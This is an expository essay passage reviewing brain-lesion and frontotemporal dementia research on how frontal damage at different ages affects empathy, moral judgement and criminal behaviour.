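If years of learning protect an adult's concern for others, brain damage should do more harm to a baby than to an adult. Researchers can test this by studying damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which links situations to their learned emotional value. Tumours, burst blood vessels and accidents sometimes destroy the vmPFC in adults and, very rarely, in small children. Adults who lose it often become cold and tactless but still know right from wrong. Several people with frontal damage from infancy grew up to steal, lie and hit others without remorse.

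### Phineas Gage

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the left cheek of Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman in New England, and out through the top of his skull. In the usual account, which Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues (2013) give in *The neurobiology of moral sense*, Gage recovered physically within months. But the previously careful foreman had become insolent and foul-mouthed, with little regard for his peers, and his employers refused to take him back.

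The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan traced the original records and found that almost all the reliable information about Gage's character comes from a few lines by his doctor, John Harlow. Harlow published his main description of the change in 1868, eight years after Gage died, and later writers added faults for which there is no evidence. Gage also spent several years driving stagecoaches in Chile, which would be hard for a man with no self-control, so he may have recovered much of his social ability. Nobody examined his brain after his death. His case is good evidence that a frontal injury can change someone's personality, but not that he stopped caring about people.

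### What adults lose and what they keep

Modern patients provide better evidence because scans show which tissue they have lost. Most have had surgery for a tumour or for an aneurysm (a weak spot in an artery) that had burst. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) review decades of studies reporting blunted emotion, poor decisions, inappropriate behaviour and weaker empathy in such patients.

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young et al., 2007) describes six patients who lost the vmPFC on both sides as adults. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. A neuropsychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses rated their social emotions, using interviews and reports from their families. Five had severe impairments in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had mild to moderate impairments. Most people's skin sweats slightly when they see disturbing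 pictures, but these patients' skin responded abnormally.

Such patients can usually still explain social and moral rules, but they often don't follow them in everyday life. They also make bad decisions for themselves. In a card game that many laboratories use, healthy players gradually learn to avoid decks that pay well at first but lose money in the long run, while patients keep choosing them. Frustration can make patients unusually angry, so their emotions are not uniformly flat.

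In 2024 Patricia Lockwood, Jo Cutler and colleagues measured concern for others through behaviour in 25 people with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants chose between resting and making a physical effort to earn rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. Those with vmPFC damage made less effort when another person would benefit, and earned less for that person, than either comparison group. Damage near the midline was associated with less helpful behaviour, but patients with damage further to the side were more helpful than those with lesions elsewhere. Damage to different parts of the vmPFC can therefore have opposite effects on helping, which an average over all patients hides.

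### Sacrificing one person to save several

Koenigs and colleagues also tested moral judgement in their six patients, in 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and in 12 healthy people. Each participant read 50 short stories and, after each one, answered whether they would do something to achieve a goal. In some stories, achieving the goal meant harming someone directly.

| Type of story | Number | Example | Patients' answers |
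|---|---|---|---|
| No moral issue | 18 | — | Similar to the other groups |
| Indirect harm | 11 | Diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one | Similar to the other groups |
| Direct harm, easy to judge | 8 | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All refused |
| Direct harm, hard to judge | 13 | Smothering one's baby to save a number of people | Agreed more often than both groups in every story |

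For the hard stories, the patients' odds of agreeing were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other brain damage. If 20 percent of healthy people agreed to some action, a 4.7-fold increase in the odds would mean that about 54 percent of patients did. These estimates are imprecise because there were only six patients, and the difference from healthy people was barely statistically significant. However, *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) cites two other studies that found the same pattern.

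Not all brain damage has this effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that people who had lost the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person. The South African women with damage to the basolateral amygdala also refused to sacrifice anyone. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and damage to the basolateral amygdala can therefore shift moral judgement in opposite directions, even though both regions help to attach learned value to situations.

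Koenigs and colleagues think that the patients lack the horror most people feel at the thought of killing somebody with their own hands, so they rely on rules they still know, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. These rules clearly forbid abandoning a baby. When the rules conflict, the patients choose to save more lives.

This explanation fits a measurement that Heinzelmann and colleagues describe. Healthy people whose skin responded more strongly to such dilemmas were less willing to approve of harm, while vmPFC patients approved of it without showing this skin response. But the theory behind the explanation is still disputed. In its best-known version, from the psychologist Joshua Greene, emotional aversion competes with reasoning about the greater good. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique, objects that the six patients' damage included an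 area to which Greene attributed that reasoning. Under his theory, one might therefore expect them to make fewer utilitarian choices, not more.

The dilemmas are a poor test of caring. Someone with no concern for others would have no reason to save five people, so agreeing to sacrifice one might reflect concern for the larger group. *The role of social cognition in decision making* also points out that nobody knows what these patients would do in a real emergency. When real money was at stake in the ultimatum game, they turned down unfair offers more often than other people, though someone coolly calculating their own gain would probably have taken the money.

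### Forgiving a failed poisoner

Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, tested moral judgement in more ordinary situations. They used 24 stories, each with four versions, in which the person either meant harm or didn't, and either caused harm or didn't. In one version of a story, a woman puts what she believes is poison in her friend's coffee, but it is sugar. In another, she believes it is sugar and poisons her friend by accident. Participants read one version of each story and rated the act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

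Nine patients with vmPFC damage judged successful poisonings, accidents and harmless acts much as seven people with other brain damage and eight healthy people did. But they judged failed attempts to harm as more permissible than either group did. All nine rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents, whereas most people tend to judge failed attempts more harshly.

The patients still rated a failed attempt as worse than a harmless act, so they had noticed the bad intention. Young and colleagues suggest that they understood the intention but did not react to it emotionally. In earlier experiments, such patients responded fairly normally to an actual loss but weakly to events they had to imagine or infer. A wish to kill a friend, unlike her death, has to be inferred.

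This helps explain why these patients can be hurtful without being cruel. Much of what people do for each other depends on imagining how someone will react, as when they leave out a remark that would embarrass a friend. A patient who feels little until the friend is visibly upset will make the remark.

### How often patients become violent

In the Vietnam Head Injury Study, Jordan Grafman and colleagues compared 279 American veterans who had penetrating head wounds with 57 uninjured veterans. They reported in 1996 that men with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe scored higher for aggression and violence than uninjured men and those with wounds elsewhere. Most of the aggression was verbal, and relatives reported physical assaults less often. The overall size of the wound did not predict aggression, so its location seems to have mattered more.

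An Iowa research group that had studied more than 25 people with frontal damage acquired in adulthood likewise found that they generally did not steal or attack people. Their poor judgement usually harmed themselves. Violence after brain injury of any kind is hard to count because definitions vary. Williams, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, cite estimates of aggression among survivors from 11 to 96 percent.

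Irritability is also different from callousness, and the Vietnam study cannot show how many of the veterans had stopped caring about their families.

### Damage in the first years of life

In 1999 the Iowa group described two young adults whose brains had been damaged in infancy. One, a woman, was run over by a vehicle at 15 months and seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole, lied constantly and attacked people. She became pregnant at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The other, a man, had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months. He had few serious problems until the age of nine, but later threatened and sometimes assaulted people, stole, and did not support a child he had fathered.

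Neither patient showed guilt or remorse. Both had normal intelligence, devoted and well-educated parents, and siblings who behaved normally. Unlike patients whose brains were damaged in adulthood, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. They approached dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as is typical of ten-year-olds.

The patients only partly resembled people with psychopathy. Their aggression was mostly impulsive, and their lies and attempts to cover up what they had done were so transparent that they seemed childlike, whereas many psychopathic people deceive others skillfully.

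*Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex in the first years of life* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) then examined all seven patients in the team's registry whose frontal damage occurred before birth or by the age of five. Six had severe social impairments. None of the three adults could live independently, and the school-age children among the six needed special help with their behaviour. Only one of the six had a general intellectual disability. None of the seven people in a comparison group with early damage outside the frontal lobe had severe social problems, although three had mild ones.

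*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft et al., 2011) describes a boy, B.W., whose left vmPFC formed abnormally before birth. His parents noticed nothing unusual until he had seizures at four, and his behaviour deteriorated from the age of six. He persuaded friends to steal for him and set fire to objects in his family's church. After his father restrained him to protect a sibling, B.W. waited until the next day and hit him on the head from behind with a wrench. His father said B.W. did it "in cold blood, without any emotion".

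His parents filled in a questionnaire about callous-unemotional traits for him and three of his siblings. He scored 9 and each sibling scored 1. Yet he could tell moral rules from conventions, and he gave pain as the reason for not punching someone. So, at least when a researcher asked him, he knew that hurting people was wrong.

### Why early damage may be worse

In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues compared moral judgement in people whose vmPFC damage began at different ages. They used 50 stories and paid special attention to those in which someone could gain by breaking a moral rule, for instance by harming an annoying boss (University of Iowa, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency*, 2014). Patients whose damage began before the age of five approved of such selfish acts most often, followed by those whose damage began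 in their school years. Patients whose damage began in adulthood rarely approved of them, much like healthy people.

People with early damage still usually approved of lying to protect someone else from physical harm. They apparently gave other people's welfare some weight, but too little when it conflicted with what they wanted.

Learning could produce this difference. In Blair's theory of psychopathy, children come to dislike acts that upset others. If the vmPFC helps them learn this dislike, a child with damage there may dislike the crying and scolding that follow when they grab a toy, but still feel nothing the next time they could grab one. B.W.'s parents described something like this. Between the ages of seven and nine, he would repeat behaviour they had punished the day before.

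The two adults whom the Iowa group described in 1999 sweated normally after a sudden loud noise. After some practice at the card game, healthy people start to sweat before choosing a risky card, but these two did not. In Byrnes's terms, the inborn reaction to something unpleasant seems to have survived, while the learned prediction of it did not develop.

Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood also lack this anticipation, so its absence alone cannot explain why early damage is worse. Adults have had decades to learn before the damage, and they have turned some of those lessons into habits and rules that other parts of the brain can store. The patients in the study of failed poisonings had lived with their damage for 15 years on average and still judged most acts normally. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, propose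 that the vmPFC evaluates an option against a moral principle and helps the amygdala produce the matching feeling. If they are right, adults who lose the vmPFC still know the principle but no longer have the feeling that normally accompanies it.

The earlier learning therefore seems to preserve good judgement better than it preserves concern. In Byrnes's model, an adult who lost an innate drive would keep caring about particular people for a while. Adults with vmPFC damage keep their drives but often lose much of their empathy and guilt, presumably because the damage affects learned values directly.

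Boes and colleagues suggest another explanation, that regions connected to the vmPFC need its signals to develop normally. A small early lesion would then disturb much more of the brain than a scan shows. The two explanations are compatible, and no human study has distinguished between them.

### Doubts about the cases

The evidence comes from very few people, and most of them are patients of one research group. The seven patients in the 2009 study appear to include the two from 1999, since their injuries, sexes and ages match. Five of the nine people in Young's study had also taken part in Koenigs's, and members of the Iowa group assessed B.W. Agreement between these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

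Referral could also bias the results. A child who loses part of the frontal lobe and grows up kind has little reason to see a behaviour specialist. Anderson and colleagues reduced this problem by including every suitable patient in their registry, but people may enter the registry because their families are worried about them. The neuropsychologist who rated the patients also knew the study's purpose, although parents' ratings of impulsiveness largely matched the neuropsychologist's.

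It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from damage to the vmPFC itself. Anderson and colleagues found no damage to the ventromedial surface, as they defined it, in three of the six patients with severe social problems, though these three had damage to nearby areas or to the fibres beneath the cortex. The only patient who had lost at least three quarters of that surface on one side was the girl who was doing well. Severed fibres might disconnect an intact vmPFC, but the results are better described as effects of early frontal damage than of early vmPFC damage.

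B.W.'s case has a similar problem. When surgeons removed tissue to treat his epilepsy, they found abnormal cells in his left amygdala as well. His seizures became more frequent as his behaviour worsened, and he had taken several drugs that affect the brain. Boes and colleagues think the amygdala is unlikely to be the main cause, because abnormal tissue near it is common in people who have surgery for this type of epilepsy, while behaviour like B.W.'s is very rare. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a combined effect.

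Family circumstances are a less likely explanation. B.W. had five siblings, his parents were attentive, and nobody in the family had similar problems. Still, he could have inherited an unlucky combination of genes that the others did not.

Some people with early or similar damage do much better. The girl in the 2009 study lost tissue at the age of five. At nine, she occasionally threatened or hit her siblings but got on well at school. Problems might still appear in adolescence, as they did in others. Her damage was only on the right side, and Anderson and colleagues speculate that the left side matters more for social behaviour in girls.

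Bahia, Takada and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*, describe a man who was hit on the head by a spinning iron bar at age nine. He lost much of the vmPFC on both sides, more on the right. He became disobedient and quarrelsome, and as an adult he attacked friends over trivial matters. But he felt guilty about what he did, and had suicidal thoughts after punching his son in front of the boy's friends. He seems to care about people but be unable to control himself, quite unlike B.W.

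| Age at damage | Person or group | Location | Behaviour towards others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before birth | B.W. | Left vmPFC, with abnormal cells in the left amygdala | Callous, manipulative, sometimes violent by plan |
| 3 months | Man in the 1999 study | Right frontal lobe | Threats, assaults and theft without remorse |
| 15 months | Woman in the 1999 study | Frontal pole and vmPFC, both sides | Theft, lying and violence without remorse |
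| 5 years | Girl in the 2009 study | Right frontal lobe, including most of the vmPFC | Near normal at nine |
| 9 years | Man described by Bahia and colleagues | Frontal lobe on both sides, more on the right | Impulsive and aggressive, but feels guilt |
| Adulthood | Koenigs's six patients | vmPFC on both sides | Little empathy or guilt, normal answers to simple moral questions |

The cases roughly follow the expected order, but they differ in more than age at injury. A larger sample could easily include a considerate adult who lost the vmPFC in infancy.

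### Lesions and crime

In 2018 Ryan Darby and colleagues searched the medical literature for people who began to commit crimes after a brain lesion, and found 17 clear cases. Some lesions were in the medial or lower frontal lobe and others were in the temporal lobes. No single region was damaged in all 17 people.

Darby's team then used a method called lesion network mapping, which uses scans of healthy people at rest to work out which regions normally become active together with the spot each patient had lost. All 17 lesions belonged to one network, and 23 less certain cases gave a similar result. The network included regions involved in moral judgement, weighing up value and working out what others think, but not those the researchers associated with empathy. This suggests that people can begin to commit crimes after brain damage without losing the ability to share others' feelings.

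In 2025 Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues compared 17 such cases with 706 people whose lesions had caused other symptoms. Those who had committed crimes were more likely to have damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects the frontal lobe to the temporal lobe. This fits the suspicion that damage to connections matters as much as damage to the cortex.

Both studies rely on very few people, all selected because they broke the law. Many others must have lesions in the same network and have committed no crime, so the maps cannot be used to estimate a patient's risk of offending. The method also infers a lesion's effect from connections in healthy brains, and critics argue that it tends to produce similar networks for quite different conditions. Darby's team, however, found that the pattern differed from those for four other syndromes.

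### Learned values and innate drives

Taber-Thomas's patients whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood approved of harming an annoying boss less readily than those whose damage came early in life. This fits better with a region that helps people to learn values and use them than with Marazziti and colleagues' suggestion that the vmPFC may be the main centre of an innate moral sense. If the damage took away something inborn, it is hard to see why the patient's age at the time should matter so much.

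On that view, the early cases show that inborn drives are not enough to make a person considerate. The drives must also shape a person's wants over many years, and frontal damage can interrupt this process. These cases provide little evidence about how people would turn out if the drives themselves were slightly different.

This is speculative, but a child born with a weak reaction to other people's distress would also fail to learn from crying and hurt faces, while learning everything else normally. Such a child might grow up with as little remorse as the woman in the 1999 study, but plan better and lie more convincingly. This would be closer to psychopathy, in which scans have mostly not found a damaged vmPFC.

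B.W.'s case comes closest to showing a large effect from a small change. His malformation was so subtle that doctors missed it on a scan when he was four and recognised it only seven years later. Two adults with lesions of similar size and location had mild social problems or none. If the malformation alone caused his problems, a small fault at the start of life did more harm than similar injuries did in the two adults. But he also had seizures and abnormal cells in his amygdala, so the disturbance was probably larger than the scan suggested.

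## Frontotemporal dementia

In frontotemporal dementia, the frontal and temporal lobes waste away over years, whereas a stroke or injury destroys tissue quickly. The disease usually affects people who have cared about their families for decades. The most common form, the behavioural variant, changes personality and conduct first. A considerate husband may stop reacting when his wife is upset, or insult her friends to their faces, while he still remembers her birthday. Such cases suggest that long practice does not make caring secure.

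### Why sympathy can go before memory

The behavioural variant typically begins before age 65, according to *Mapping the clinical correlates of brain hypoperfusion in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (2026). Doctors look for at least three of six features: disinhibition, apathy, loss of empathy, compulsive behaviour, changes in diet, and poor planning and self-control. Memory and spatial ability remain fairly intact. *Clinical characteristics and neuropsychiatric profiles of young-onset dementia* (2026) describes 11 patients in northern Thailand whose average age at diagnosis was about 60. Seven of them had an early loss of sympathy or empathy, the most common core feature in the group.

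In behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, sympathy can fail first because of where the disease starts. Alzheimer's disease begins in and around the hippocampus, as Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, so forgetting comes early. The behavioural variant damages the anterior cingulate cortex and the frontoinsula, where the frontal lobe meets the insula. *Enhanced Positive Emotional Reactivity Undermines Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* places both in a network that supports emotion, awareness of the body and empathy. The network also includes the amygdala, hypothalamus and brainstem, which degenerate too.

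The disease is hard to interpret in Byrnes's terms because these regions include both the source of the innate drives and parts of the brain that learn. A patient who stops caring may have lost some of the drives, the values learned from them, or both.

### A mutation that waits for decades

Most cases have no single known cause, but in 20 to 30 percent of cases, one faulty copy of a gene, inherited from either parent, is enough to cause the disease. *Examining empathy deficits across familial forms of frontotemporal dementia* attributes most of these inherited cases to three genes, MAPT, GRN and C9orf72, each of which accounts for roughly 5 to 10 percent of all frontotemporal dementia. MAPT codes for tau, a protein that can form clumps inside nerve cells. Harmful GRN mutations usually cut the supply of the protein progranulin by about half. In faulty copies of C9orf72, a short stretch of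 DNA repeats far too many times. All three faults eventually kill nerve cells.

Carriers have the mutation from conception, but their families usually notice nothing until middle age or later. Carriers seem to learn to care about others in the ordinary way and then lose that concern as the tissue dies, though subtle earlier differences could have escaped notice. The mutation may change very few DNA letters, like the MAOA mutation in the Dutch family, but the person's behaviour changes because a great deal of brain tissue is lost. We therefore learn little from inherited cases about someone whose drives were slightly different from birth.

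### Knowing a rule and being moved by it

Lough, Kipps and colleagues (2006), in *Social reasoning, emotion and empathy in frontotemporal dementia*, tested 18 patients and 13 healthy people in Cambridge. The patients scored 28 out of 30 on average on a standard test of memory and general thinking. Relatives filled in an empathy questionnaire about each patient, once for the time before the illness and once for the present. Scores for empathic concern fell from 13.4 to 7.1 on a scale that runs to 28, and those for perspective taking from 9.1 to 2.1. Ratings of the patients' own distress in tense situations did not fall, so they had not simply become calmer about everything.

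The "before" ratings depended on relatives' memories, which years of strain may have influenced. The remembered score for concern was already slightly below the middle of the scale, perhaps because the disease had begun before anyone recognised it.

The same patients then judged 16 short scenes set in a school. In eight, a child harmed someone, for example by hitting another child in the face. In the other eight, a child broke a convention, for example by walking out of a lesson without permission. On average, patients called 7.6 of the eight harmful acts wrong, and healthy people called all eight wrong.

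The groups differed in how serious they thought the acts were. Out of 80 points, healthy people gave the harmful acts 66 and the breaches of convention 40. Patients gave them 60 and 50, and the difference between those two scores was too small to be statistically reliable in so few people. James Blair, one of the researchers, had adapted the test to study psychopathy. If he is right that harm feels especially wrong because of the victim's distress, we would expect these answers from people who remembered the rule against hitting but felt little for the child.

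Mendez, Anderson and Shapira found a similar gap between moral knowledge and moral judgement in *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*. They gave a test of moral knowledge and two moral dilemmas to 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. The patients with frontotemporal dementia still knew ordinary moral rules, but they judged differently from the other groups when a dilemma called for an immediate emotional reaction. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* cites later studies in which patients were more willing than usual to harm someone directly for the greater good, but answered normally when the harm was indirect. Adults with damage to the vmPFC show the same pattern.

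Dementia seems to disturb moral judgement more widely than those focal injuries do. Capitani and colleagues reviewed 17 studies. In one of them, 21 patients judged failed attempts to harm someone too leniently, as people with vmPFC damage do, but also judged accidents too harshly. They apparently gave more weight to outcomes than to intentions.

People with frontotemporal dementia may seem cold partly because they have trouble working out what others think. In Lough's study, patients explained 2.4 out of 10 cartoon jokes that depended on a character's mistaken belief or ignorance, compared with 6.4 for healthy people, but did nearly as well on jokes about physical events. The disease therefore weakens cognitive empathy, which most psychopathic people keep. The patients' apparent coldness may be mostly confusion.

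*Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia* tests this possibility. In the study, 37 patients at an early or mild stage and 30 healthy people watched scenes of deliberate and accidental harm. The patients did worse on every part of empathy. Poor planning and difficulty recognising emotions and working out other people's thoughts seemed to explain their problems understanding and judging the scenes, but did not explain their loss of empathic concern. This is good evidence that concern itself fails, although the statistical adjustment can only remove the influence of abilities that the tests measured well.

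### Offers of money and imaginary shocks

Economic games complement relatives' ratings by recording choices the patients make themselves. In *Fair play*, O'Callaghan, Bertoux and colleagues (2016) had 22 patients and 22 healthy people respond to offers in the ultimatum game. When only the fairness of the offer varied, both groups accepted equally often. In other rounds the researchers added social information meant to make people kinder or more inclined to punish, and in both cases the patients adjusted their decisions less than the healthy people did. The patients' acceptance rates were related to how much empathic concern they had lost in everyday life.

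The participants responded to offers rather than making them, so the experiment did not directly test generosity. It suggests that patients can keep a simple standard of fairness and still fail to consider the person making the offer. The patients also differed from people with vmPFC damage, who rejected unfair offers more often than usual.

Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, came closer to measuring what another person's pain is worth to a patient. They compared 23 patients with the behavioural variant and 20 with Alzheimer's disease. In each of 82 rounds, a participant chose between more electric shocks for more money and fewer shocks for less money. The shocks were for the participant in half the rounds and for another person in the rest, but the participant always got the money. The researchers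 then estimated each person's aversion to harm, κ, from the choices:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how much more attractive the harmful option is. Someone with a κ of 0 considers only the money, and someone with a κ of 1 considers only the shocks. A hypothetical person with a κ of 0.6 would want at least 1.5 units of money for each extra shock to somebody else. The behavioural-variant group's κ was 0.33 lower after adjustment for age, sex and general thinking ability. If the hypothetical person's κ fell by that amount, they would want at least about 0.37 units per shock.

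But the patients were also less averse to shocks for themselves, by almost the same amount (0.32), so part of what they had lost may be a general dislike of bad outcomes. It is also unclear how well the choices predict behaviour, because the researchers delivered no shocks and did not pretend that they would. 21 of the 23 patients with the behavioural variant were men, compared with half of the Alzheimer's group, which makes it hard to adjust for sex.

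### Indifference, lost control and crime

A patient who has lost self-control may blurt out an insult, regret it, and still care about other people. Apathy can also look like coldness when a patient no longer starts anything, even a conversation with their own children. *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* distinguishes the loss of sympathy from the social withdrawal of apathy or depression, because patients who have lost sympathy also react less to other people's feelings. Some patients are cheerful and joke a lot but show no warmth.

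Phan's results support the distinction between indifference and lost control. Among all 43 patients, those who were less averse to harming others broke more rules in nonviolent ways, and their relatives rated them as more callous. Harm aversion was not linked to aggressive behaviour, and it did not depend on patients' scores for attention and planning. An aggressive patient may therefore have a different problem from a patient who steals out of indifference.

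Crime is an even cruder measure, but it allows comparisons between diseases. Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in San Francisco for words such as "arrest", "shoplifting" and "trespass". They counted only behaviour that began during the illness.

| Diagnosis | Patients | Any behaviour that could count as criminal | Such behaviour as a first symptom | Violence or threats | Reported to police |
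|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural variant | 171 | 37.4% | 14.0% | 6.4% | 19.9% |
| Semantic variant, which mainly affects knowledge of words and objects | 89 | 27.0% | 7.8% | 3.4% | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 545 | 7.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.1% |

The definition was broad enough to include speeding, urinating in public and unwanted sexual advances. The contrast also results partly from how doctors diagnose the behavioural variant, because disinhibition and loss of empathy are among the signs they look for. For the same reason, they may ask these patients' families about misconduct more often.

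The motives can differ widely. One woman with the behavioural variant enjoyed emptying bags of rubbish from a moving car and watching each piece bounce. A man kept asking strangers for their telephone numbers and told the police he felt no remorse. A woman with the semantic variant stole sweets and loose change because she was obsessed with sugar and shiny objects. An 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, in her confusion, wheeled a trolley of unpaid groceries out of a shop, intending to give them to a food bank.

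Larger studies also find more criminal behaviour in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease, but their estimates of how common it is differ widely. Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, combined 14 studies and found criminal risk behaviour in an average of 53 percent of patients with the behavioural variant and 12 percent of those with Alzheimer's disease. Ginters, Talaslahti and colleagues (2025), in *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline*, searched Finnish police records for the four years before and after diagnosis and found crimes recorded for 160 of 1,059 people with frontotemporal dementia of any kind, or 15 percent. The figure was 6 percent for people with Alzheimer's disease, who were older on average.

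Police never hear about most rude or reckless behaviour, which probably explains much of the difference. Most of the Finnish offenders committed crimes only before diagnosis. Ginters and colleagues suggest that patients later become too ill to offend, receive more care, or lose their driving licences, so a fall in crime after diagnosis doesn't mean that patients have regained concern for others.

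Courts have trouble judging patients who can explain that what they did was wrong. Darby, Edersheim and Price point out in *What Patients With Behavioral-Variant Frontotemporal Dementia Can Teach Us About Moral Responsibility* that the usual grounds for excusing someone apply to people who cannot reason about right and wrong. These patients often can, but knowing that an act is wrong no longer restrains them.

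### Still the same person?

Relatives sometimes describe the change as losing the person. One wife said it was as if somebody else had crawled into her husband's skin. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) investigated which symptoms give people this impression. They used online support groups to recruit 248 friends and relatives of patients, mostly spouses who saw the patient every day. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a comparison disease that mainly destroys muscle control.

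Participants answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. They also rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 64 traits. The researchers compared the 15 traits that people in an earlier survey considered most relevant to morality, such as honesty, loyalty, generosity and compassion, with the 15 considered least relevant, such as curiosity, humour and artistry.

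| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| How much does the illness impair daily activities? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The illnesses disrupted daily life about equally, so general disability cannot explain why patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed most changed. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the effect of each kind of change while holding the others constant. A patient whose moral traits had changed by one standard deviation more than average scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on identity change. Language problems had a small effect (0.15), while memory loss (−0.03), depression (0.03) and changes in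 non-moral traits (−0.01) had almost none.

Moral change was also the strongest predictor within each form of dementia. For frontotemporal dementia the researchers used four symptoms (antisocial behaviour, apathy, reduced empathy and loss of inhibition) instead of the traits, and the coefficient was 0.80. For Alzheimer's disease it was between 0.5 and 0.6. Memory loss had a coefficient of 0.28 in the Alzheimer's group, and chance alone would produce a link that strong about one time in ten. A larger sample might have shown that memory matters too, so the claim that amnesia has no measurable effect on perceived identity is too strong for this group.

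The same person rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, which could create a link between the two ratings. A wife who feels that she is living with a stranger may think worse of him in every way. But in that case, ratings of humour and curiosity should also have predicted how much patients seemed like strangers, and they did not. The raters had joined support groups, though, and relatives who are coping well may have less reason to join.

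The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that studies like this one confuse being a different person with being very unlike one's former self. A wife who calls her husband a stranger still visits him because he is her husband. The philosopher Kevin Tobia found that people were more likely to say that a man with a brain injury was no longer the same person if he had become cruel than if he had become kind. Dementia mostly changes moral traits for the worse, so some of the effect may come from the loss of goodness rather than from moral change itself.

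These objections limit what we can conclude from the survey about personal identity, but they matter less for the study of caring. Moral change also predicted how far the relationship had deteriorated (0.59), but this link almost disappeared (0.06) once the researchers accounted for how much the patient seemed a different person. A single survey cannot establish which of these changes came first. Because the model treats all 15 moral traits as one factor, it also cannot separate the loss of compassion from the loss of other traits such as honesty.

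### Decades of caring and the tissue behind it

In mice, one session of looking after pups made a female's care hard to disrupt. People with frontotemporal dementia have had a lifetime of practice at caring for others, yet many lose their concern within a few years. Even values held for decades still need living cells to make them matter to a person. As in adults with vmPFC damage, knowledge of right and wrong seems to outlast concern for others.

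The loss may not always be permanent. One patient in Liljegren's study had all the signs of the behavioural variant, including theft, violence and sexual advances, but his behaviour became more appropriate as his illness progressed, and an autopsy revealed Alzheimer's disease. Perhaps he kept his values but for a time could not act on them, or perhaps he just became less active.

Some patients lose sympathy for others while they still do well on memory tests, but this does not show that slight damage is enough to cause the loss. Memory tests do not measure how much of the frontal lobe has gone, and most studies begin after families have already noticed a problem. Phan's team found that patients who were less averse to harming others had a thinner cortex in the right vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal region. Concern may weaken gradually as tissue disappears. The link could also arise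 because the team analysed two diseases together, one of which does more damage to that region and more harm to social behaviour.

People who carry one of the three mutations could help to settle this, because researchers can follow them from before they have symptoms. Repeated scans and tests of concern for others would show whether caring declines in step with tissue loss or holds steady and then collapses. Even then, the result would describe how a mature brain copes with losing cells, not how a child with slightly weak social drives grows up.

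## Why severe lack of caring is rare

No two people have exactly the same innate drives, and upbringing varies even more. Yet most people end up caring about at least their family and friends. If slight differences in wiring often abolished caring, many people would lack it, so the rarity of such people seems to support the robust hypothesis. But severe lack of caring could be rare for several reasons, some of which are compatible with a fragile value generator.

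### How many people

Nobody has counted the people who care about no one, so the closest figures are for psychopathy. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies with 11,497 participants and estimated a prevalence of 4.5 percent, though individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent.

Much of this variation comes from the measure. Researchers who used Hare's checklist or a shorter version of it found psychopathy in 1.2 percent of people on average, while those who used other measures, mostly questionnaires, found it in 5.4 percent. The estimates also varied with the people tested, from 1.9 percent in the wider community to 8.1 percent among students and 12.9 percent among staff of certain companies and organisations. All the student samples answered questionnaires, which may explain part of the gap between measures.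 That gap narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis that accounted for the type of sample.

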